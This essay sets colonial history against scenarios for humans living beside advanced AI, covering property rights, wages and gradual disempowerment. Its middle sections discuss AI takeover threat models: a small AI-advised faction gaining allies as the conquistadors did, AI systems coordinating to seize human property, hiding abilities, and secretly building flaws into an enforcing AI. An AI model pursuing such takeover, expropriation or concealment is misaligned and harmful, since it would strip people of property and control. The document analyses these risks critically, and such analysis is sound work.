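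The researchers compared cochineal towns with others that had similar populations, climates and disease risks. In any given year, the cochineal towns were a fifth as likely to disappear. They were 13 percentage points more likely to exist in 1790, and their populations that year were 1.7 times as large as the others'.

Other products helped much less. Europeans also wanted cacao and gold, but they could plant cacao in other colonies, and they could seize gold mines and force people to work in them. Towns that had produced cacao or gold lasted about twice as long in the records as similar towns, but were no larger by the end of the colonial period. The Aztecs had prized quetzal feathers, but few people in Europe bought them. Towns that supplied the feathers were more than 86 per cent smaller than comparable towns by 1790.

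Producing a valuable good therefore helped most when outsiders could neither copy it nor take it by force. The comparison includes only 74 cochineal towns, and some settlements may have disappeared from the records because their residents moved. It is still much stronger evidence than a few famous cases, because the towns faced the same empire and many of the same epidemics.

An average can hide a combination like this. Suppose 60 per cent of towns normally survive, and that making a valuable good raises the figure to 80 per cent only if outsiders can't copy the good. If half of the towns that make valuable goods make ones that outsiders can copy, 70 per cent of the whole group will survive. A study that ignored copying would report a gain of 10 percentage points, although half of these towns gained 20 points and the rest gained nothing.

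Legal rights and bargaining power may work together in a similar way. The Cherokee won a ruling that the president would not enforce. Māori had a treaty, but they also had muskets and far outnumbered the Europeans when they signed it. This comparison is only suggestive, since the two peoples differed in many other ways and both lost most of their land.

### Conditions that ran out

Some protection disappeared because outsiders found a substitute. Cochineal was the world's best source of red dye until chemists developed synthetic dyes in the late nineteenth century. By then, its growers had benefited from European demand for more than three centuries, far longer than the San of the Kalahari benefited from the ivory boom.

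The economic cost of a political system could also rise. Henn and Robinson argue that many African societies deliberately organised themselves to stop anyone from building a centralised state, and that they succeeded. This protected people from rulers at home for a long time. According to UChicago News' *In pre-colonial Africa, political decentralization was by design*, decentralisation had a fairly small economic cost before industrialisation, but a much larger one once these societies faced European trade and colonial rule.

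Ethiopia's rifles were good enough in 1896 but not in 1935. A state that adopts its rivals' methods has to keep up as those methods improve. Suppose it starts with a quarter of its rival's military strength, and the rival's strength doubles every 20 years. To catch up in 40 years, roughly the time Japan had between the arrival of the American warships and its war with China, the state must double its strength every ten years. If the rival's strength doubles every five years instead, the same growth will leave the state with only a sixty-fourth of the rival's strength after 40 years.

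### Causes that are hard to separate

Many societies had several of these conditions at once. China, Japan and Turkey had old states, large populations, advanced weapons, long exposure to Eurasian diseases and little empty farmland to attract settlers. If such countries did better than others, a regression might show a benefit from early statehood that actually came from immunity or crowded farmland.

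The timing results in the 2012 study suggest this problem is real. Early development alone accounts for a little under a quarter of the variation in when colonisation happened across all 92 colonies, but only 6.8 per cent among the 62 in Asia and Africa. Much of its apparent effect on timing may therefore come from the contrast between those continents and the Americas and Oceania, where people had far less exposure to Eurasian diseases. The three measures of early development were still statistically significant in Asia and Africa, so early development probably had some effect of its own.

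The effects of disease are also hard to separate from those of losing land. In Tepetlaoztoc, a town in central Mexico, the spread of livestock disrupted local food production and made recovery from the population collapse nearly impossible, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Colonialism, Epidemics, and Resilience*. A historian with only the population figures might attribute the whole decline to epidemics. Because hunger and disease made each other worse, even complete records might not show how much of the decline each caused.

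## Would AI systems respect human property?

Writers on AI have drawn opposite conclusions from the history of conquest. Some point to small European forces that brought down large empires, and worry that an AI system could do the same. Others reply that conquerors seldom took everything, and that AI systems that owned property would want to keep everyone's property secure. Both sides get some of the history wrong, and several of the mistakes affect their conclusions.

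### Small forces with large armies of allies

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, used three conquests to argue that a new AI system might not need godlike technology to take over the world, although it would start with almost no resources. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean from enemies who sometimes had more cannon.

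Kokotajlo concludes that a force with somewhat better technology and more diplomatic cunning can defeat a vastly larger society, even if it knows little about that society at first and its own members are fighting each other.

Readers objected that disease explained much of the conquistadors' success. Kokotajlo first limited the claim to "times of chaos & disruption", then read three history books and withdrew the limit. The timing of the epidemics partly supports both sides. Cortés took the Aztec emperor hostage in 1519, before smallpox reached central Mexico. But the Spanish fled the capital in 1520 with heavy losses, and by the time they besieged it in 1521, smallpox had killed many of its defenders. In Peru, an epidemic and a civil war were under way before Pizarro attacked.

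Kokotajlo points out that neither plague nor civil war helped Albuquerque. However, he overstates Albuquerque's success when he writes that by 1513 Albuquerque had completed a plan to shut rivals out of the Indian Ocean trade. Albuquerque failed that year to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, and Asian merchants kept shipping spices through the Red Sea for much of the century.

Local allies matter more to the argument than disease. In the final attack on the Aztec capital, about 1,000 Spaniards fought beside 80,000 to 200,000 Indigenous warriors. Many had their own reasons to fight. The Aztecs had never conquered Tlaxcala, one of these allies, although Kokotajlo describes it as a city that was thinking of rebelling.

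Kokotajlo's June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, describes conquest as working through this alliance-building. In his account, a conqueror persuades people to obey, and each victory brings in allies for the next battle. The original post describes a scenario in which a human faction with AI advisers defeats its rivals, and the advisers then turn out to be the real rulers.

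This is a much better description of the fall of the Aztecs than 500 men against millions. But it means Kokotajlo's conclusion depends on the larger society being divided into factions that would rather join the newcomer than each other. Three famous victories are also not enough to estimate how often small forces win. Asked about failures, Kokotajlo mentioned perhaps six to twelve expeditions that wandered around the Americas and starved.

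A takeover could also leave much property in place, as the Spanish conquest did in central Mexico.

### Retiring among robots

In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson (2009) compares living among far more capable robots to retiring in a foreign country. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly want cheap goods and protection from theft. They need law-abiding neighbours more than neighbours who share their values. Hanson expects people to live comfortably on their "retirement income" if robots settle disputes with them under the same law that robots use among themselves.

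*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies that shared values could be worth far more than trade. An economy of AI systems that wanted above all to please you would do much more for you than one that only sold you things. Hanson doubts that anyone could guarantee such values. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, a response to the philosopher David Chalmers, he argues that it would be easier and safer for older generations to pay younger ones to keep particular loyalties than to prove that no later AI system could have bad values.

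Hanson's conclusion depends on people having legal rights that someone will enforce. The Cherokee won a Supreme Court ruling but still lost their land because the president would not enforce it. Similarly, robots would need a reason to keep protecting people who had nothing left to sell.

### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi suggests such a reason in *The case for AI property rights*, a post last edited in January 2026. Assadi, who works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, proposes that AI systems should be able to earn wages, own property and make contracts. They would then have something to lose from expropriation, the taking of property without the owner's free consent or full payment. If they took human property, each would have to worry that its own might be taken next.

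Assadi's example is Alaska, where property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it all, and could easily win a war over it. But people everywhere would wonder whether their own property was safe, and would work and invest less.

The argument depends on how far that fear would spread. Suppose an AI system owns property worth 100 and would gain 5 by helping to seize human property. If helping raised its own risk of losing everything by 10 percentage points, the expected loss would be 10, so it would refuse. If the risk rose by only 1 point, the expected loss would be 1, so it would help.

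In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 interview on the AXRP podcast, host Daniel Filan argued that the risk might hardly rise, because AI systems could agree to take property only from those who produce nothing. Assadi replied that every system could expect better ones to make it obsolete someday, so it would not want a rule that let others take property from the obsolete. He added that even a system that would never become obsolete might fear a strike by weaker systems that worked for it. Filan answered that the strongest systems could take the weaker ones' computers and use them to run more copies of themselves. Assadi thought the weaker systems could threaten to destroy the computers first.

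Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921. Industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Civil war caused some of this, but seizing peasants' grain plausibly made them plant less.

But Filan's objection is about owners who produce nothing. Japan's government ended the samurai's stipends in the 1870s and gave them bonds instead. India abolished its former princes' allowances in 1971. After the Second World War, Japan made landlords sell most of their tenanted farmland at low prices. These groups were partly or wholly rentiers, people who live from owning assets rather than from work. They shared a legal system with the governments that cut their incomes, and their losses did not cause a general collapse of property rights. However, they generally kept their lives and some of their wealth.

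Even when productive people lost their property, other owners felt safe. American settlers took nearly all Native land and still trusted their own deeds. In England, enclosure ended villagers' shared rights and made landowners' titles more secure, although both groups lived under the same Parliament.

The powerful seem less likely to dispossess weaker people when they fear that the same could happen to them. Georgia's settlers never expected to end up in the Cherokee's position. The strongest part of Assadi's case is that AI systems might well have this fear if they expect to become obsolete.

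### Was total expropriation rare?

Assadi also argues that conquerors seldom took everything, citing the British in India, the Mongols and the Spanish in Mexico. In the interview, Assadi adds that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobility. This is all broadly true, but these conquerors wanted people to tax and put to work, and rulers often kept more than their subjects did.

Where newcomers wanted the land for themselves, the people already living there often lost all or nearly all of it. Many Native nations in the United States have no recognised land today, and most of the others have only a small fraction of their former land.

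Assadi thinks conquerors took more when the gap in technology and organisation was larger. Japan offers some support for this, since it had a well-organised state, quickly adopted Western technology and was never colonised. But the Cherokee had ploughs, mills and a written constitution, and lost their land anyway. The hunters around Hudson Bay lived much less like the English than the Cherokee did, yet many kept their hunting grounds through the eighteenth century because the English wanted their furs. What the newcomers wanted seems to explain these cases better than the size of the gap. AI systems that needed land and energy but no human workers or taxpayers would be more like settlers than like the British in India.

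Assadi argues that expropriating the Cherokee did not serve even the United States. On this account, Thomas Jefferson's policy of encouraging Native people to farm and sell their spare land was working until Andrew Jackson abandoned it. Removal then made other Native nations distrust American offers, which led to more expensive wars.

Some of this is wrong. Many Cherokee had farmed long before Jefferson, and their success made them less willing to sell their land, so the policy was failing to obtain it.

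Indian removal may well have made later negotiations harder, but the United States kept signing treaties with tribes until 1871, and a larger army also made war more likely. The people who benefited from removal did not pay most of its costs. Georgians got cotton land and gold, while federal taxpayers paid for the soldiers. A policy can therefore be bad for a country and still profit the people who demand it, and a seizure could likewise benefit an AI system while others bore the damage.

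Filan worried that if one AI system seized human property, others might follow. If 200 systems each had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of doing so, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one did, and the others would then have less reason to hold back. Assadi agreed that this was concerning but suggested that AI systems might police one another, as the United States should have policed settlers on Cherokee land.

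That comparison is not reassuring, because the government that should have stopped the settlers instead removed the Cherokee. Seizures in the United States spread from one Native nation to the next without threatening the settlers' own property. If AI systems followed the same pattern, a first seizure would put all other people's property at risk but pose little risk to the AI systems' own.

Filan also pointed out that taking part of a people's property was common and sometimes benefited those who took it. Assadi agreed, and called Jefferson's plan economically rational, though not necessarily just. Assadi expects AI systems to end up with most of the world's property because they will earn and invest more than people. If they can acquire it legally, they would have less reason to start a war over the rest.

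But people can also lose property legally. *On Owning Galaxies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that advanced AI could get people to sign away everything in binding contracts. Māori and Native Americans lost much of their land through legal sales.

### What happened in Tasmania

Assadi considers Tasmania the clearest case in which total expropriation made sense for the conquerors. The gap between the British and the Aboriginal Tasmanians was enormous, they shared no legal system, and the British supposedly had no Tasmanian authorities to negotiate with. Assadi argues that people will not be in the Tasmanians' position if AI systems develop gradually within human law.

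The Aboriginal Tasmanians were modern humans whose ancestors had reached Tasmania about 40,000 years ago, though the post compares them to humans from half a million years ago. Negotiation with them was also possible, since a government agent later persuaded most of the survivors to leave. They went to a government settlement on Flinders Island, not, as Assadi says in the interview, to a penal colony on "Baffin Island".

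The post also says the Tasmanians died out. In the interview, Assadi acknowledges a surviving population descended from Aboriginal women and seal hunters, but calls the Tasmanians "basically extinct". Thousands of people in Tasmania identify as Aboriginal today.

These corrections weaken the idea that Tasmania was unique. The British wanted its grasslands for sheep, had convicts to do the work, and faced a small population with almost no guns. A shared legal system might have helped, though Māori lost most of their land despite having a treaty.

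### Trading instead of fighting

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) also want AI systems to have contract and property rights and the right to sue for harm. Their argument relies on the gains from trade rather than on the fear of having one's own property taken next. Their model starts with people and an AI system whose goals conflict, and each side can attack the other or leave it alone.

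| | AI system attacks | AI system leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI system 0 |
| **People leave it alone** | People 0, AI system 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. A contract not to attack would be useless, since a successful attacker could destroy the courts that would enforce it.

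But courts could enforce small contracts, such as one that gives an AI system computing time in return for a new vaccine. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth 5,001, slightly more than a surprise attack would be. Salib and Goldstein also cite research that found less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading with each other.

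In the model, trade requires trust, because a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. It also requires patience. Salib and Goldstein write that if both sides value later gains less, they will generally just need more exchanges, but no number of exchanges is enough if they discount the future too much. If each exchange is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/0.001 = 3,000, and attacking yields more.

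Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal will not protect people in the long run if human labour loses its value. Comparative advantage could preserve that value even if AI systems were better at every task, but only if they were short of a resource that people did not need. For example, a system short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its computing power for something else. But if it were short of energy, which people also need, it would do the work itself, and Salib and Goldstein say it would have a strong incentive to let people starve.

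Their conclusion therefore depends on people having something that AI systems need and can't easily replace. Mexico's cochineal towns had such a product for more than three centuries.

Assadi's proposal does not depend on AI systems wanting human workers, since people could live entirely on income from what they own. Assadi also expects that paying AI systems wages would encourage alignment, meaning getting the systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Developers could recover their costs only by building systems that chose to hand over some of their earnings. Salib and Goldstein instead take the level of alignment as given.

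Filan thought that if developers could train AI systems to give away their wages, they could probably also train them not to harm people, so property rights would be much less necessary. Assadi replied that later systems might drift away from the first ones' values, and that property rights could protect people if that happened.

Salib and Goldstein think these rights could also help deter AI systems from doing harm. Punishment would do little to deter a system that already expects its owner to delete it, but a system with property could be fined.

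### How AI systems would differ from settlers

Most settlers brought their own law, whereas AI systems are developing under human law, so Hawai'i is a closer comparison than Tasmania. American and European planters in Hawai'i bought and leased land under the kingdom's laws. The businessmen who overthrew the queen in 1893 kept the system of private property on which their wealth depended. Private owners generally kept their titles, but Native Hawaiians lost their self-rule, and the new government took the Crown's lands. This supports Assadi's view that newcomers who own property will want to preserve property law, but it also suggests that they might take over the government.

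People also design and train AI systems, which no conquered society did with its conquerors. One commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* thought AI systems might keep following their developers' written rules, including rules against breaking the law, so that today's property would carry over into the new economy. Another doubted that rules written for chatbots would control a far more capable system. The history of conquest can't settle this disagreement. If training works reliably, it could protect people without any of the advantages that helped earlier societies survive.

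Better coordination could make AI systems less afraid that their own property would be taken next, because they could promise one another to take only from people. Assadi doubts that they could fully trust such promises, since each would have reasons to hide its abilities and might break an agreement later. They might jointly build another AI system to enforce the agreement, but one of them could secretly build a flaw into that system.

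Assadi thinks people could keep the rights they understand even if AI systems coordinate far better than people do. Amazon is far better organised than someone selling ice cream on a beach, but it does not seize the ice cream. That comparison leaves out the police and courts, which Amazon does not control. Filan suspected that AI systems might develop ways of cooperating that people could not learn, just as animals can't learn to use contracts.

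Assadi accepts that a sudden advance would be worse, because an AI system that quickly outgrew everyone else would have nobody to fear and no reason to respect property. This could happen if AI systems improved their own software faster and faster. In the post, Assadi puts the chance of that at 5 to 10 per cent. Assadi thinks it unlikely because the supply of chips would stay fixed during such a burst and the systems would have to produce all their own data. In the interview, Assadi gives a 5 to 10 per cent chance of a disaster such as human extinction or enslavement if AI systems get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

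Gradual change gives people time to make agreements, but the stronger side may not keep them. Māori far outnumbered Europeans when their chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, but within a generation they were a minority and the colonial government was confiscating their land.

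## What people could earn and decide beside an AI economy

Secure property rights would do little for people who own almost nothing. Most families live on wages, so a lot depends on whether anyone would still pay people for work that AI systems could do more cheaply. The trappers of Hudson Bay and the cochineal growers of Mexico did well from trade because their stronger neighbours could not easily do without them.

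### When companies can copy the better worker

Suppose a person needs $10 a day to live, and an AI system can do the same day's work for $2. If employers pay $12 for that work, AI companies will run more copies until the price falls back to $2, and nobody will pay a person more than $2 for it. The person still has a comparative advantage in something, but as *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out, the principle of comparative advantage is about how to divide up work and doesn't guarantee anyone enough to live on.

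The example keeps living costs fixed. If AI systems also grow the food and build the houses, the person might need only 1 a day, so a wage of 2 would be plenty. Running a copy could also stay expensive, because every copy needs computer chips.

The economics writer Noah Smith's argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2026 repost of an earlier essay, depends on chips being scarce. In his example, an AI system can use one unit of computing to provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. But the same unit could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, so it goes to engineering and the human doctor sees the patient.

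Chips have been scarce. In a June 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that it cost more to rent an H100, a widely used AI chip, than it had three years earlier, although the world had far more computing power. But if chip factories expand until Smith's unit of computing costs $100, patients can get the AI's $1,000 appointment for $100. If five of the human doctor's appointments are worth one of the AI's, the doctor can charge only about $20 for each. Smith replies that a richer society will keep finding valuable new uses for AI, which will keep computing expensive. That could happen, but only if demand from new uses grows as fast as the supply of chips.

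Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would happen if computing power grew without limit. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also advises the AI company Anthropic, assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of valuable work. Some of this work, such as producing energy, is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Other work, such as hospitality, is supplementary, because the economy can grow even if the amount stays the same. AI ends up doing at least part of all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes:

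*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *S*)

*Q* is the amount of computing power, *S* is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, and *A* is the output from each unit of computing power. Workers together earn *AS*. If *S* and *Q* are both 100, workers get half of all income. If *Q* then grows to 9,900, output is 50 times as large and workers get 1 per cent of it. Their wages haven't fallen, but they no longer rise with the economy. Supplementary work wouldn't let them earn more, because companies would automate it if it paid more than the cost of the computing needed to do it.

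Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. They could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so an efficient economy could not pay them less in total. Individual workers could still lose badly, especially if AI suddenly learned the last task that only they could do. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with AI companies for land or energy, but thinks the harm would be limited, partly because AI would help to expand the supply of both. Restrepo adds that wages and rents together would still rise, but people who pay rent and don't collect any could end up worse off.

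Other models give different results because they make different assumptions about the hardest tasks. In Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages may rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for AI. If the complexity of human tasks has a limit and AI reaches it, wages collapse. Wages can start falling before then if automation outpaces investment, and scarce resources in fixed supply can make the fall worse.

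*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that workers could keep a fixed share of income if production always needs a single physical task that only people can do. If that task has a weight of 0.3 in the production formula, their share is 30 per cent however much computing there is. This holds only if robots never learn the task. The formula also fixes each side's share in advance, so it can't be used to test whether the workers' share would stay at 30 per cent.

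### Horses, ants and villagers

For a long time, new technology created more work for horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how the railway cut the daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 in early 1830 to one in 1833. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the use of horses in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Engines then improved until they could do almost all the work horses did. By 1960 the US horse population was 85 per cent below its peak.

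Comparative advantage didn't keep horses in work. In the essay's example, a horse can plough 1 acre a day or move 5 ton-miles of goods, while a tractor can plough 5 acres or move 50 ton-miles. The horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing, and each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to move 10 more ton-miles of goods. If each ton-mile earns 0.50, the horse is worth 5 a day. If its food, stable and care cost 6 a day, the farmer is better off without it. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930 as tractors spread, but that was not enough to save the horses' jobs.

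In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) gives three reasons why people might do better beside AI than horses did beside engines. Engines beat horses by a similar margin at every task, whereas AI is far better than people at some tasks and only a little better at others, so people and AI gain more by specialising. People can also use new machines, which horses couldn't. And people own the AI systems, so they can spend the profits on things that other people make.

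A commenter on the forum thread *What about the horses* objected that the money needed to support a person could pay for more AI systems, which would do the work better. This objection seriously weakens Tabarrok's first reason unless chips or energy are scarce. His second reason is also weaker if AI systems can use the new machines themselves. His third reason seems the strongest, but it depends on how many people own a share of the profits.

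Horses also had no choice about working for people. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* stresses that the theory assumes each side can refuse to trade and live on its own. The San of Dobe could do that as long as they had wild food to go back to.

Grace (2023) thinks we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want, even though they could do useful work. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, and Grace guesses that they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5. People who expect advanced AI to ignore human interests sometimes point out that we don't trade with ants, but AI systems can talk to us, so they could at least offer us a deal.

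Grace concedes that people may eventually have less to offer AI systems than ants could offer us, but adds that even someone without useful skills can gain by agreeing to get out of the way. The United States made such deals with many Native nations, but a deal is worth much less to people who can't safely refuse it.

The Cherokee had many skills, but Georgia wanted their land. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on Native Americans: "Their labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on." English enclosure is a milder comparison, because landowners who took over the commons still needed labourers to work the fields, whereas AI companies might need only the land.

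This could happen without anyone breaking the law. A field might earn its owner 500 a year from wheat, or 5,000 a year under solar panels that power a data centre. The owner gets richer by switching, but if many owners switch, everyone pays more for bread. Smith considers this a greater danger than the loss of jobs, and points out that agribusiness already uses most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short. Smith wants laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

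### Paying for a human touch

Some work might keep its value because customers want a person to do it. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, calls this work the relational sector and includes teaching, nursing, hospitality and craftwork. Imas expects the sector to grow as automation makes other things cheap. A similar shift happened when farming became more productive. Families spent a smaller share of their income on food, and farming fell from about 40 per cent of American jobs in 1900 to less than 2 per cent today, as workers moved into factories and then services.

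In an experiment by Imas and a colleague, people bid for art prints. A print by a human artist gained 44 per cent in value if it was the only copy, while one made with AI gained 21 per cent. This suggests that people value human work partly because it seems harder to reproduce. But a premium on art prints does not show that billions of people could earn a living from work valued this way.

Phil Trammell, an economist who joined Imas in the interview with Patel, is more doubtful. Trammell imagines a Mongolian economist centuries ago who predicts that once everyone has enough yogurt, yurts and transport, they will spend all their money on singers. People instead found many other things to buy, and singers still get a negligible share of spending. Trammell expects AI to produce new goods too.

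People who sell services only to one another still need outside income to buy food and power, and their wages depend on that income. Suppose a community's members get 100 a year from investments and spend 40 per cent of their total income on one another's services and the rest on goods that AI systems make. Their total income is 100/0.6 = 167, including 67 in wages. If investment income falls to 10, wages fall to 6.7.

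If a few people own most of the assets, everyone else may need to win their favour. Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* describes relational jobs as a return to a much older idea of work, in which who you know matters. The Agta of Luzon had personal ties like these with their farming partners, who usually had more say over the terms.

### American wages and hiring in 2026

American workers have received around 60 per cent of national income for more than a century, even as machines took over many tasks. Some economists think the share has fallen over the past 20 to 30 years, but in June 2026 Imas told Patel about research that used consistent accounting methods and found no fall.

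Trammell points out that no product is fully automated yet, because people still do much of the work further back in the supply chain. In the American computer and electronics industry, for example, capital receives only about half of the income when suppliers are included. We therefore can't infer from the long historical record what would happen to wages if AI took over that work too.

AI also seemed to have had little effect on hiring by June. Imas cited an analysis by the Budget Lab at Yale that found hardly any sign of an effect across the economy. Growth in demand for junior software developers may have slowed a little, while demand for senior ones had, if anything, risen. Imas warned that companies might lay people off mainly to look as if they were keeping up with AI, so layoffs are weak evidence of what AI can do.

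Employment figures can also miss a slow loss of pay. Machines replaced American telephone operators between about 1920 and 1940. Imas notes that the operators generally found other work, but at lower pay.

### Living on what you own

Someone who needs 10 a day, or 3,650 a year, could get it from assets of 73,000 that return 5 per cent a year. Many people have far less than that, since the poorer half of the world's adults own about 2 per cent of its wealth.

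Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes a society of such rentiers. Companies can copy software minds, called ems, as often as they like, so an em's wage falls to roughly the cost of running it. Humans can't live on that wage, and those without assets, insurance or help from others could starve. The rest own land, shares and other property. Because the economy doubles in less than a month, even a small investment could soon make its owner rich. Humans live like retirees, mostly outside the crowded em cities, and have little influence over what happens there.

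Someone who lives comfortably off their assets can still end up with a shrinking share of the economy. If the owner of the 73,000 spends all the income, the assets stay the same size while the economy grows. At 20 per cent a year, the economy would be 38 times as large after two decades, so the owner's share would be a thirty-eighth of what it had been. The owner could live as before unless the growing economy pushed up the price of land and energy. If the cost of living doubled, the owner would need 146,000.

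Governments could give everyone an income or a share in AI companies. Imas worries that regular payments would make people dependent on whoever was in power, much as India's former princes lost their allowances when the government decided to stop paying them. Shares would give people property, but nobody knows which companies will make the profits.

### Would governments still need people?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system rebelled. They think governments have served people largely because governments needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems did most of the work, generated most of the tax revenue and ran the police, governments would have much less reason to educate people or listen to them. Protests would also become much less effective, because soldiers and police officers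 can refuse to attack a crowd, but obedient AI systems would not.

They give oil-rich states as an example of governments that rely less on taxing their citizens and so have less reason to answer to them. Norway has remained a democracy despite earning a great deal from oil, but it was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still depends on its people's work and taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford even basic needs. They compare the relative kind to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America today, which produce remarkable art and have stronger ties with one another but are marginal within modern states. The comparison fits culture, but it leaves out that most of these peoples became marginal by losing nearly all their land.

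Rulers did not always treat people well when they needed their labour. Lords in eastern Europe needed peasants' work so badly that they stopped peasants from leaving, and the Spanish worked the Taíno to death. Work gave people influence mainly when they could withhold it, as the hunters around Hudson Bay could. The San of the Kalahari better fit the idea that people lose power when they are no longer needed. Most of them lost their value to traders and chiefs when the elephants ran out, and they soon had little bargaining power.

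French farmers show that political influence can outlast economic importance. They used votes and organisation to keep their subsidies long after most of their children had left for the towns. But they were a small group, and a productive human majority could easily afford to help them. If AI systems replaced nearly everyone's work, no such majority would exist to pay for the rest.

Native nations in the United States are a stronger counterexample. The federal government depends very little on their taxes or labour, yet tribal governments have gained authority in recent decades, and incomes on reservations have risen. People can therefore recover some self-rule even if the larger economy hardly needs them. But Congress can still reduce the tribes' powers, and the recovery came only after they had lost most of their land.

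Smith thinks governments would probably step in before AI took so much energy that people starved, because societies seldom let people starve. Kulveit and colleagues reply to this kind of argument that people who relied on the state for income would be even more dependent on it, just as it stopped needing them. Imas cites the observation that a rise of 2 per cent in unemployment can completely change a country's politics, so voters might demand protection early, while governments still need their work. Trammell doubts that such protection would last, and expects countries run by AI to outcompete those that insist on human judges and lawmakers.

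### Communities apart

People who could not compete with AI systems might still make a living by working for one another, as they would in Restrepo's zone without AI. One commenter on *Learning (more) from horse employment history* hopes that a superintelligent AI would treat people as American society treats the Amish. The Amish do well beside a much richer economy, but they depend on its customers and courts.

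A human community beside an AI economy could lose its land even if the courts enforced its title. Suppose its land is worth 1 million, and it sells furniture to outsiders to pay a property tax of 1 per cent, or 10,000 a year. If AI companies bid up land prices twentyfold, the tax rises to 200,000. Cheap machine-made furniture could cut the community's income at the same time. It would then have to sell land to pay the tax, as many Native families did after allotment.

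A tax exemption or a law that kept AI companies from buying land in the area would prevent this. Either would need a protector strong enough to turn those companies away, such as a government that people still controlled or AI systems that their developers had successfully trained to respect human communities. The isolated Awá of Brazil depend on Guajajara patrols and on a government that could sell the timber instead of protecting them.
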